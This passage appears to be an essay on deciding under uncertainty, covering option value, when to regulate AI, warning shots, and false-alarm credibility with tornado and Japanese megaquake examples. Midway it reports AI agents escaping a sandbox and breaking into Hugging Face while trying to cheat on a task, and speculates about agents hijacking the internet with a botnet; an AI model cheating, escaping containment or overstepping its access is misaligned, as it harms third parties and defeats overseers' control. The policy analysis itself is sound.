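A better reply is that acting too early can also do enormous harm. If AI could cure most diseases, a long delay would mean many deaths, and if a careless pause handed the lead to a reckless developer, it could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Anyone who treats the loss as unlimited has to accept that either choice could lead to it, and multiplying both probabilities by infinity doesn't show which choice is worse. The comparison then depends on how likely each scenario is.

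When a limited budget forces a choice among precautions against the same catastrophe, the size of the loss often doesn't affect which is best. Suppose two measures each cost $1 billion a year, and one prevents 1 percent of the loss while the other prevents 0.1 percent. The first prevents ten times as much loss per dollar, whether the total loss is $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion. The choice depends on *e*, the share of the loss a measure prevents, which people who argue about the size of the catastrophe often leave out.

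Estimating that share means describing how the harm would happen and where the measure would interrupt it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The main difficulty with AI is that there are possible catastrophes nobody has thought of yet, so no list will be complete. But writing out the steps can reveal dangers that nobody had considered, or show that a frightening story depends on several unlikely events in a row.

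## When waiting for more information pays

A city planning a sea wall may do better to wait a year if a survey of the fault will be ready by then. The formulas for acting early and late did not include this possibility.

When a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this in 1974, using the development of wild land as their example, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Option value exists even for someone who cares only about average results, not risk.

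Suppose a government could clear a forest for a mine that would earn 10 in its first decade and 60 in its second. If left standing, the forest earns nothing in the first decade. In the second, it will be worth 100 if one of its plants yields a medicine and nothing otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely, and botanists will know which is true by the end of the first decade.

Clearing the forest now earns 70, and never clearing it earns 50 on average. A government that compared only those two choices would clear it now. If it waits, it can keep the forest when the plant is valuable and open the mine when it isn't, which earns 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average. Without the botanists' report, a government that waited would open the mine ten years late and earn 60. The report is therefore worth 20, which is twice the 10 in early income that the government gives up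 by waiting.

The case for waiting here depends on both irreversibility and timing. If the government could restore the forest for free, it should open the mine at once, collect the 10 and then decide, for an average of 90. If the botanists reported only after the second decade, waiting would lose 10 and gain nothing.

### The case for delaying AI rules

Lawmakers who regulate AI early are writing rules for systems they have not seen. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading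 model from a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill would not have covered it.

Mistakes like these can be hard to correct. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that a company can revise its own safety policy as often as it likes, but each change to a law requires a new political battle. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Giving an agency new powers is also hard to reverse. Regulators may also overestimate the danger. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an economic model in which society should adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large. They ask what happens if a regulator greatly exaggerates that damage, which could cause a long, needless delay. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds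 of thousands of deaths, because people kept burning dirtier fuels.

On this view, legislators can always add a missing rule next year, whereas a bad one may last for decades.

### Irreversible rules and irreversible technology

Waiting until next year to make a rule may be too late, however, because adopting a technology can also be irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology whose scale can grow but never shrink. People learn about it partly through use and partly through the passage of time, since some side effects take years to appear. Expanding it slowly delays the benefits but preserves the option of stopping if it turns out to be harmful. The reasons for delaying a rule can therefore also be reasons for delaying the technology.

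As a second example, suppose there is a one in four chance that a new technology is dangerous, in which case it will do 100 of harm next year. A rule costs 10 a year and prevents all the harm if it is in force from the start. By the end of this year, everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous.

Adopting the rule now costs 12.5 on average if lawmakers can repeal it (10 this year plus a one in four chance of another 10) and 20 if they can't. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, a late rule still costs 10 and prevents only part of the harm, because the technology has already spread. Waiting is better than a repealable rule only if the late rule would prevent more than 60 percent of the harm, and better than a permanent rule only if it would prevent more than 30 percent.

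AI rules vary in how permanent they are. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a proposed rule requiring developers to report their safety tests, which was abandoned after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Statutes last longer because Congress passes few bills; only 27 became law in 2023. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that even a complete halt to AI development would probably not last extremely long, because people would not forget about something so valuable. That is plausible for a halt, but less reassuring about burdensome rules that only keep a useful technology expensive, which is the complaint about nuclear power regulation.

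*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that AI could become harder to control through the spread of computing hardware, continued improvement in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return, so the paper recommends erring on the side of caution.

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. A new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have written sensible rules for the car's effect on cities, and by 1960 many cities depended on cars.

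Waiting for more information makes sense only if the information will arrive early enough for protective measures to take effect before the event, and if someone will act on it.

### Will the information arrive before the event?

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that uncertainty about AI's timing will probably last "until the events are upon us", and that by then only blunt, hurried responses will be left. Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

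Information about what AI can do may also arrive late. Karnofsky considers the risk that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A regulator would want to know which weapons AI could help make, which kinds of people it could help and how much, but may not get solid answers until systems that pose the danger already exist.

Many people in AI policy expect a smaller disaster, which they call a warning shot or a wake-up call, to settle the matter first. Leicht gives several reasons in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that it may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first serious harm may come from a determined and well-funded group, and it may be too large to serve as a warning. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses could build up so gradually that no single month looks alarming.

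The best evidence against this pessimism comes from the period after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter on AI. According to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Developers carried on, and researchers have learned a great deal from the systems that followed. The catastrophe that many signatories feared has not happened.

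Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was so little to study. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models offer plenty of evidence about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. They have also revealed benefits and dangers that people could only guess at in 2023. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which is useful for both defending and attacking networks.

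Even people worried about AI had doubts about the letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for that proposal. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for training their next big models anyway, and that little would have changed when the pause ended.

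In hindsight, a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little and delayed some of what researchers have since learned. But a few uneventful years are only weak evidence that going ahead was safe. Amodei also runs one of the companies that the letter asked to stop. And even if waiting was right in 2023, when models could do little on their own, it may not be right for more autonomous models.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on their task, according to Lawfare, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed. LawAI (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures around that time. Nobody was hurt and the economic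 damage was minimal. People quickly recognised the OpenAI incident as a warning, as the title of Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) shows.

So a warning did come before any catastrophe. Leicht also expects AI's part in a cyberattack to emerge only after the public has lost interest, but Hugging Face said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility within days. A criminal gang would have had no reason to accept responsibility, and its AI-assisted attack might still pass for an ordinary one.

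### Will it leave enough time?

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years. If both are right, a government that began preparing only after the July incident started too late. In June, Amodei had already warned that early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology.

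People can also misread information that reaches them in time, especially when something is growing exponentially. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year.

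Kolt and colleagues argue that when a risk spreads quickly through connected systems, the losses from delay often multiply, whereas the losses from acting early often only add up. Suppose a harm doubles every month and a safeguard costs a fixed amount each month. Introducing the safeguard six months too early wastes six months of spending, while introducing it six months too late lets the harm grow to 64 times its original size.

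This is a good argument for safeguards that are cheap and easy to remove. Kolt and colleagues' own example of early action is requiring extra guardrails when the interim results of a safety test look worrying. The argument is weaker for halting AI altogether, because lost economic growth compounds too, and not every harm from AI spreads like an infection.

### Will anyone act on it?

A warning might not slow AI developers down, even if it frightens all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build general AI in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Because the harm is the same in both positions, it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Learning that a disaster would be worse than expected therefore barely changes the incentive to race. If developers rate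 their own odds above a rival's, a warning can even speed them up. In the model, a warning helps only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

The response to the July incident fits that model only in part. Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, both because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. It did not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei says limits on the pace of progress need coordination among companies and, in some cases, government support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had considered a forced slowdown premature until the attack on Hugging Face.

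Congress moved quickly by its own standards when members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on overseeing the most advanced AI, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the discussion draft had come out only seven weeks earlier, so the work had started before the incident became public. But by 9 September Congress still had no law on how companies should report AI incidents or who should investigate them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The final version of the White House's own AI framework, which it had shown companies in early August, contained no process for public incident reporting.

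IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* says that a separate Senate bill, under negotiation in September, was motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The event that prompts politicians to act may be different from the one that exposes a danger.

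Leicht worries more that a warning will lead to the wrong policy. France responded to German rearmament in the 1930s by strengthening the Maginot Line, and in 1940 the German army went around it. A scandal over a faked video could likewise produce strict rules on fake videos but do little about more dangerous systems. Leicht suspects that the first shock will matter most, because politicians will have taken sides and passed laws before the next one. If so, people who are waiting for a warning should prepare their proposals now and get better at tracing harm back to AI, so that they can explain the event while the public is still paying attention.

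### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but immediately build the institutions they would need to regulate well later. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement by the institute where both of them work, sets out four assumptions behind the idea:

- Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
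- Its abilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such importance for national security will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight will take years.

The essay recommends eight kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Developers give sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest, with audits to follow |
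| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law |
| Information sharing | Agencies, allied governments and companies set up secure channels |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Some rules take effect only under stated conditions, and an agency keeps the definition of an advanced model up to date |
| Testing | Governments fund their own testing bodies and support independent ones |
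| Security | Governments set standards for protecting model weights and research secrets from theft |
| Hiring | Agencies recruit AI experts more easily and can call on a reserve of outside specialists in an emergency |
| State laws | Congress does not override American states' AI laws before it has settled on a federal approach |

Most of these measures would demand little of developers. The abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. "Radical" refers to public spending, which Winter and Bullock think should be almost unlimited because so much is at stake. They would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money on a given measure. The United States now spends far less than that implies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

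The proposal mainly addresses the shortage of time. A government with experts, test results and secure channels already in place could use a warning that would otherwise come too late. If AI progress stalled, taxpayers would have lost some money and developers almost nothing. A government could also build this capacity without first agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

But having the capacity to act does not ensure that anyone will use it. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Officials could fully understand a danger and still lack the legal power to stop it. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. That concern is serious, but without those powers a new restriction might have to go through Congress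 in the middle of an emergency. Of their eight measures, conditional rules come closest to solving this problem, and lawmakers would have to pass them in advance.

The capacity may not last either. The reporting rule disappeared after a change of president. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has been the main American technology regulator. That reader expects building an expert staff there to become much harder.

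Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They also recommend their measures to people who want stricter rules, because a treaty banning advanced AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law in April 2026. Five months later, the head of a leading AI company was calling for limits on the pace of progress, so what is politically realistic can change quickly.

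A well-informed government could still lose the ability to restrain AI while it was deciding what to do. Better security would make models harder to steal, but nothing on the list would keep powerful chips from spreading or stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. Preventing either would probably require some binding rules before anyone could be sure they were necessary. Barnett thinks governments can still preserve their ability to restrain AI at relatively small cost if they act soon.

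## What unfulfilled warnings do to credibility

Anyone preparing for a danger that cannot be dated has to act on warnings, and most of those warnings will pass without the event. The people who gave them may then be accused of crying wolf. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly raises false alarms about a wolf, so his neighbours stop coming to help, and when a real wolf comes, it eats the sheep. The boy has lost his credibility, which is how much a source's warnings change what its audience believes or does.

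### Four meanings of crying wolf

The boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for almost any alarm that comes to nothing, including those a careful and honest person would have raised. When a warning goes unfulfilled, the source may have lied, been overconfident, given a sound warning of something unlikely, or prevented the event by warning of it, and these cases deserve very different responses.

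An unfulfilled warning should damage credibility most when it was a lie. The boy who cried wolf shouted whether or not he had seen one, so his shouts carried no information, and his neighbours were right to stop listening.

An overconfident forecaster is sincere but gives probabilities that are too high. Suppose a forecaster issues ten separate warnings at 90 percent and only five come true. If 90 percent had been accurate, a record that bad would turn up about once in 600 tries. Listeners can still use this forecaster's warnings if they learn to treat "90 percent" as roughly 50 percent.

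Faulty software can produce a similar error. On 16 October 2026, people from Hokkaido to central Japan received an alert to brace for strong shaking. The warning system had put the magnitude of an earthquake near the Kamchatka Peninsula at 9.9, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026). The actual magnitude was 6.9, and people in Japan barely felt the earthquake. After a similar mistake in 2020, the agency had decided to stop using sensors more than 700 kilometres from an earthquake to calculate its magnitude. *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this safeguard was not working. The agency admitted this and apologised the same day. An error like this is a good reason to trust a system less until its operators have found and fixed the cause.

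When a sound warning of something unlikely goes unfulfilled, it gives people little reason to doubt the person who gave it, because that person expected nothing to happen. If a shepherd says there is a 1 percent chance of a wolf tonight and none comes, his neighbours have almost no reason to think less of him.

Finally, a warning can work so well that the event never happens. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing these programs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people decided the danger had never been real, while many programmers said their repairs had prevented serious failures.

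We can test the programmers' claim by looking at computers that nobody had repaired. Some failed before 2000, such as shop payment systems that could not handle cards expiring that year. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected program got pregnant women's ages wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results. But countries such as Italy and Russia, which started repairs late and spent much less than others, had little trouble too. If unrepaired computers had been about to bring down banks and power grids, those countries should have suffered most. They relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they had so little trouble. The repairs prevented many failures, but the most extreme predictions were probably overconfident.

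The year-2000 bug had a known date, so everyone could check the result on the same morning. When a danger cannot be dated, someone who warns of it can always say that it is still coming, or that people's precautions have held it off. Listeners should then ask for evidence of what happened where nobody took precautions.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

Grace argues that people should expect to hear many warnings for each real wolf. If losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad as responding to a warning, it is worth accepting as many as 99 false alarms to save the flock once. This is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 1 in 100. When the chance of a wolf is just high enough to justify responding, 99 warnings in 100 will be false.

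Grace thinks that treating every false alarm as a disgrace also does harm, because people who see a real danger may keep quiet until nobody can deny it. That may be too late if the protections take a long time to put in place. Grace accepts that a problem remains, since a careless alarmist can always claim that each failed warning was a sound warning of something unlikely.

The person who gives a warning is often not the one who has to respond to it. The shepherd stands to lose his flock, while his neighbours lose a morning's work each time they run up the hill. Suppose losing the flock would harm the neighbours only ten times as much as responding. They should then come only if the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, which means fewer than nine false alarms for each real wolf. A shepherd who shouts at every 2 percent chance and neighbours who stay at home are both being reasonable, given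 what each stands to lose. But because the shout sounds the same whatever the chance, the neighbours will also stay at home when it is 50 percent.

The shepherd could solve much of this problem by shouting how likely it is that there is a wolf. He could also ask for less, such as a glance out of the window, or pay the neighbours for their time. People can believe a warning completely and still decide that acting on it isn't worth the effort, so neighbours who stay at home don't necessarily think he is lying.

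Grace's limit of 99 false alarms also assumes that a false alarm doesn't weaken later responses. If weaker responses did as much damage as the false alarm does directly, the shepherd should wait until the chance of a wolf reaches about 2 percent, and the limit would fall to about 49. If weaker responses did much more damage than that, the limit would fall much further.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

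About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, the effect should show up there, but the two main pieces of evidence conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

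Simmons and Sutter also compared this effect with the benefit of giving people more notice and found the two about equal. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by warning of more tornadoes and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms and missing more tornadoes.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people would take protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, and so were those who believed alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the warnings closely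 notice more of the false ones and also take shelter more often.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties across the country, whereas Lim and colleagues asked people in one region about their behaviour. People may not act as they say they do in surveys, and death tolls depend on much besides trust. For example, where forecasters struggle to tell which storms will produce a tornado, residents may also struggle to see one coming, which would raise both false alarms and deaths. Between the two studies, smartphones also changed how people receive warnings.

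Both results could be right if false alarms affect only a few people. Suppose that 90 percent of those in a tornado's path take shelter, and that all the deaths occur among the other 10 percent. If false alarms led two more people in every hundred not to take shelter, deaths would rise by a fifth, in the middle of Simmons and Sutter's range. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of 4,162 people, split evenly between places with few and many false alarms, would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall in sheltering from 90 to 88 percent.

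False alarms may also affect residents through institutions. A resident who doesn't know the county's false-alarm ratio may still depend on a school or employer that has become slow to respond to warnings. Without some explanation of this kind, it is hard to see how a ratio that residents don't know could affect their trust in the warnings.

The casualty study is a good reason to count lost trust among the harms of a false alarm. But neither study is evidence that one or two false alarms destroy a source's credibility. Americans have heard far more false tornado warnings than accurate ones, and many still take shelter.

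### Japan's megaquake advisories

Tornado warnings cover the next few minutes, so a false one is over quickly. Japan has tried telling the public when the chance of a great earthquake rises from very low to low, which is closer to the problem of warning about events that cannot be dated.

Japan set up its present warning system for the Nankai Trough in 2019, after a government review concluded that earthquakes were difficult to predict. If an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 strikes in the trough's probable source region, officials issue a "Megathrust Earthquake Attention" advisory. After one of magnitude 8 or more, they issue a "Megathrust Earthquake Alert" and may ask people in the most exposed places to leave, because the chance of another earthquake of that size is then about 10 percent. Japan started a separate system for its northern coast in December 2022 because a magnitude 7.2 earthquake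 had struck two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011.

Three of these advisories had the following results.

| Date and region | Earthquake that triggered the advisory | Chance of a great earthquake within a week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024, Nankai Trough | Magnitude 7.1 off Miyazaki | About 0.5 percent | None followed |
| 9 December 2025, Hokkaido and Sanriku | Magnitude 7.5 off Aomori | About 1 percent | None followed |
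| 20 April 2026, Hokkaido and Sanriku | Magnitude 7.7 off Sanriku | About 1 percent | None followed |

The usual chance in both regions is about 0.1 percent a week. The official guidelines put the 2024 figure at about 0.4 percent, while The Japan Times gives 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

#### August 2024

The first Nankai advisory came at the height of the summer holidays. Officials said a great earthquake was more likely than usual, but told people to carry on with daily life while checking their preparations. Many found this baffling. Some towns closed their beaches, some railways stopped or slowed their express trains, and shops sold out of water. Travellers cancelled hotel bookings, and the mayor of Shirahama, a seaside resort, took the town's complaints to the government.

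The University of Tokyo surveyed 9,400 people during the advisory week, and only 2.1 percent said they had changed travel or leisure plans. Naoshi Hirata, who heads the committee that assesses the Nankai Trough, said the data showed that most people acted calmly. But 2.1 percent of the population can be a large share of a resort's guests. If one person in ten had a trip planned that week, about a fifth of those trips would have changed.

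Local governments were no better prepared than hotels. The Japan Times reported that in a Cabinet Office survey, more than 60 percent of the municipalities at risk said they had been confused about how to respond, and 12.8 percent did not fully understand the system or know what to do. The confusion was partly caused by the guidelines, which dealt mainly with the higher alert and covered little about the advisory that officials issued, so some towns opened evacuation centres or called off events while others did not.

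In July 2025 the government announced that it would revise the guidelines, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025). It planned to add a section for local governments and to list responses to each kind of notice, on matters such as schools, public events and places of refuge. Towns could still adapt these to local conditions. For the higher alert, the government also wanted towns to decide in advance which areas below sea level people should leave for a week.

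The best evidence on households comes from Ohtani and Hayashi's *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*. They surveyed people about the system in July 2023, before it had been used, and again a few days after the advisory ended. The figures below are for seven prefectures where most or all of the population lives in the at-risk area.

| Share of people who | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew roughly what the advisory was | Over 40% | Over 70% |
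| Thought it meant at least a 50 percent chance of a great earthquake within a week | Over 60% | About 30% |
| Stored drinking water | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| Stored food | 42.0% | 52.1% |
| Kept an emergency bag ready | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Had secured their furniture | 32.5% | 36.9% |

This looks like a modest success, although a deadly earthquake on the Noto Peninsula in January 2024 may account for some of the improvement. During the advisory, 26.5 percent of people checked their stocks of food or fuel and 23 percent checked their emergency bags. Only about 5 percent moved to a safer place in the house to sleep, which takes almost no effort, and 24.7 percent did nothing. More than half stopped feeling any sense of crisis within about three days.

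Ohtani and Hayashi also asked what people would do if a future advisory came with a stated probability. Compared with 2023, fewer said they would buy supplies, secure furniture, stay off work or take most other precautions. The question fixed the probability, so a better understanding of the odds cannot explain the fall, which suggests that the uneventful outcome had made people less willing to act. But more people said they would check their emergency bags, and at low probabilities the share who would do nothing fell by almost ten percentage points. Some of the change may therefore be a sensible move from demanding precautions to easy ones. More than 70 percent wanted the advisories to continue, and about half of those wanted better public explanation beforehand.

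#### The seismologists' objections

Several Japanese seismologists think the Nankai Trough advisory system should not exist in its current form. Manabu Hashimoto, formerly of Kyoto University, argues that advisories at such low odds disrupt society needlessly and that regular ones could make people complacent. Hashimoto would rather people stayed prepared all the time. Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University compares the advisory to an experiment on the entire country. Both also worry that constant attention to the Nankai Trough makes people in other regions feel safe. Before the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government had concentrated on the Tokai region, farther east, and people around Kobe thought a major earthquake was unlikely where they lived.

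Robert Geller, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, has made related criticisms for decades. In 2011 he pointed out that the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck places that official maps rated as relatively low risk. He also said the 2024 advisory had almost nothing to do with science, because nobody can tell in advance whether an earthquake is a foreshock.

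Earthquakes cluster, so a large one is more likely after a magnitude 7. Geller is right that nobody can identify a foreshock in advance, but estimating a probability of 0.5 percent doesn't require that. Hashimoto's objection is more serious. On the northern coast, 51 ordinary weeks at 0.1 percent and one advisory week at 1 percent add up to a risk of about 6 percent, and only a sixth of that falls in the advisory week. A family that stores water only during advisories is therefore unprepared for most of the risk. Advisories make more sense for precautions that nobody can keep up all year, such as sleeping in outdoor clothes or avoiding a beach with no high ground nearby.

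Hirata defends the advisory by saying it was never a prediction. He compares it to drivers switching on their hazard lights when they see congestion ahead. The lights don't mean a crash is coming, but drivers behind still benefit from paying attention.

#### The northern advisories

The next advisory came at two in the morning on 9 December 2025, less than three hours after the earthquake that triggered it, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. It went more smoothly than the one in 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Why Japan issued an advisory for a possible megaquake* (2025) contrasts its practical advice, to have an emergency bag ready and be able to run, with the vague advisory of 2024. In April 2026, officials again put the odds of a megaquake at 1 percent, compared with the usual 0.1 percent. CP24's *Earthquake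 sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reports that they asked residents of 182 municipalities to confirm their evacuation routes and check their emergency food while carrying on with daily life.

Better instructions may not be the only reason, since neither northern advisory fell in the peak summer holiday season and many people on that coast remember the 2011 disaster.

Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed its residents after both northern advisories. 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, reports that 57.5 percent had heard of the advisory by the time of the second one, up from 39 percent before the first. Ninety percent thought Japan should keep issuing them. During the second advisory, 34 percent checked their emergency supplies and 25 percent stayed ready to flee at once, but 31 percent took no action. The city opened a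 voluntary shelter on the first night, and six people used it.

Yoshio Nakamura, who runs the city's disaster office, expects people to get used to the advisories if they keep passing without a disaster. He is watching whether people make a habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

### What a quiet outcome should do to trust

If the official odds were right, the chance that none of the three advisories would be followed by a great earthquake was

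0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.975.

Three quiet weeks were therefore the expected result 97.5 percent of the time. To see how little they should affect trust, suppose that someone gives equal weight to two possibilities. Either the agency's odds are right, or the advisories are worthless and the chance in each of those weeks was only the usual 0.1 percent. In the second case, three quiet weeks had a probability of 0.999³, or about 0.997. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agency is right becomes

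0.975 / (0.975 + 0.997) ≈ 0.494.

Confidence in the agency should fall from 50 percent to 49.4 percent. Even 77 advisories in a row with no event, each for a 1 percent risk, would reduce it only to about a third.

By contrast, a single great earthquake during an advisory at 1 percent would raise the probability that the agency is right from 50 percent to 91 percent, because the earthquake would be ten times as likely if the agency were right. This asymmetry is why Grace's careless alarmist is a problem. Anyone can issue low-probability warnings, lose almost no credibility when nothing happens, and gain a lot if one happens to come true.

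The result is quite different for a listener who mistakenly takes each advisory to mean a 50 percent chance of a great earthquake. If the agency did mean that and were right, the probability of three quiet weeks would be one in eight. By the same calculation, the listener's confidence falls from 50 percent to 33 percent after one quiet advisory and to 11 percent after three. This listener is reasoning correctly from a mistaken premise. In 2023, more than 60 percent of the people in Ohtani and Hayashi's survey would have started from that premise or a more extreme one.

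### Why trust may fall anyway

The name "Megathrust Earthquake Attention" sounds like a prediction, so Ohtani and Hayashi suggest one that refers to strengthening preparations. They would also replace the mixed instructions given in 2024 with a single request to strengthen preparations as far as possible without disrupting daily life.

People may also judge a warning by how things turned out, even if they understood the odds. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that this affected their results. They note that in the University of Tokyo's survey, held while the advisory was still in force, three in four people expected an earthquake. In their own survey, held after the quiet week, only about 30 percent recalled thinking that a great earthquake was at least 50 percent likely. Some people may have forgotten how worried they had been. But the three in four included 44.8 percent who expected an earthquake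 that would not be large, which was reasonable in Japan just after a magnitude 7.1. Only 30 percent expected a large one, so the two results may be closer than they seem.

The cost of a warning also affects whether people support the next one, even if they believed the first. A hotel owner who lost a week's bookings in August 2024 can accept that 0.5 percent was an honest figure and still oppose another advisory. Like the tour operators at Whakaari, the owner pays for a precaution that mainly protects other people. Explaining probability more clearly cannot restore credibility lost this way.

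Most people also can't easily tell a sound warning from an error. Someone in northern Japan who received a phone alert in October 2026 for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake may remember it and the two advisories as three times that nothing happened, even though only the October alert was a mistake.

### What helps

Stating the probability lets listeners adjust their expectations correctly, and it works best alongside the usual figure, because "one percent" alone may sound negligible and "ten times the usual risk" alone may sound terrifying. Some evidence suggests that stating the probability helped in 2024. Before the advisory, most people thought that such a notice would mean at least a 50 percent chance of disaster. During the advisory week, while officials and newspapers repeated that the odds were about one in several hundred, only 30 percent expected a large earthquake. That is still a lot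 of people, and the comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

When a warning asks only for small actions, a false alarm does little harm to the people who respond. If checking an emergency bag takes ten minutes and the chance of a great earthquake is 1 percent, the check is worthwhile for a family if it would save them more than about 17 hours of trouble in the earthquake. The same odds would not justify closing every hotel on the coast. The person who warns and the people who respond are also more likely to agree on a small request, because an action that takes almost no effort is worthwhile for nearly everyone. But a request can be so mild that people see no reason to bother, which may be why a quarter to a third did nothing.

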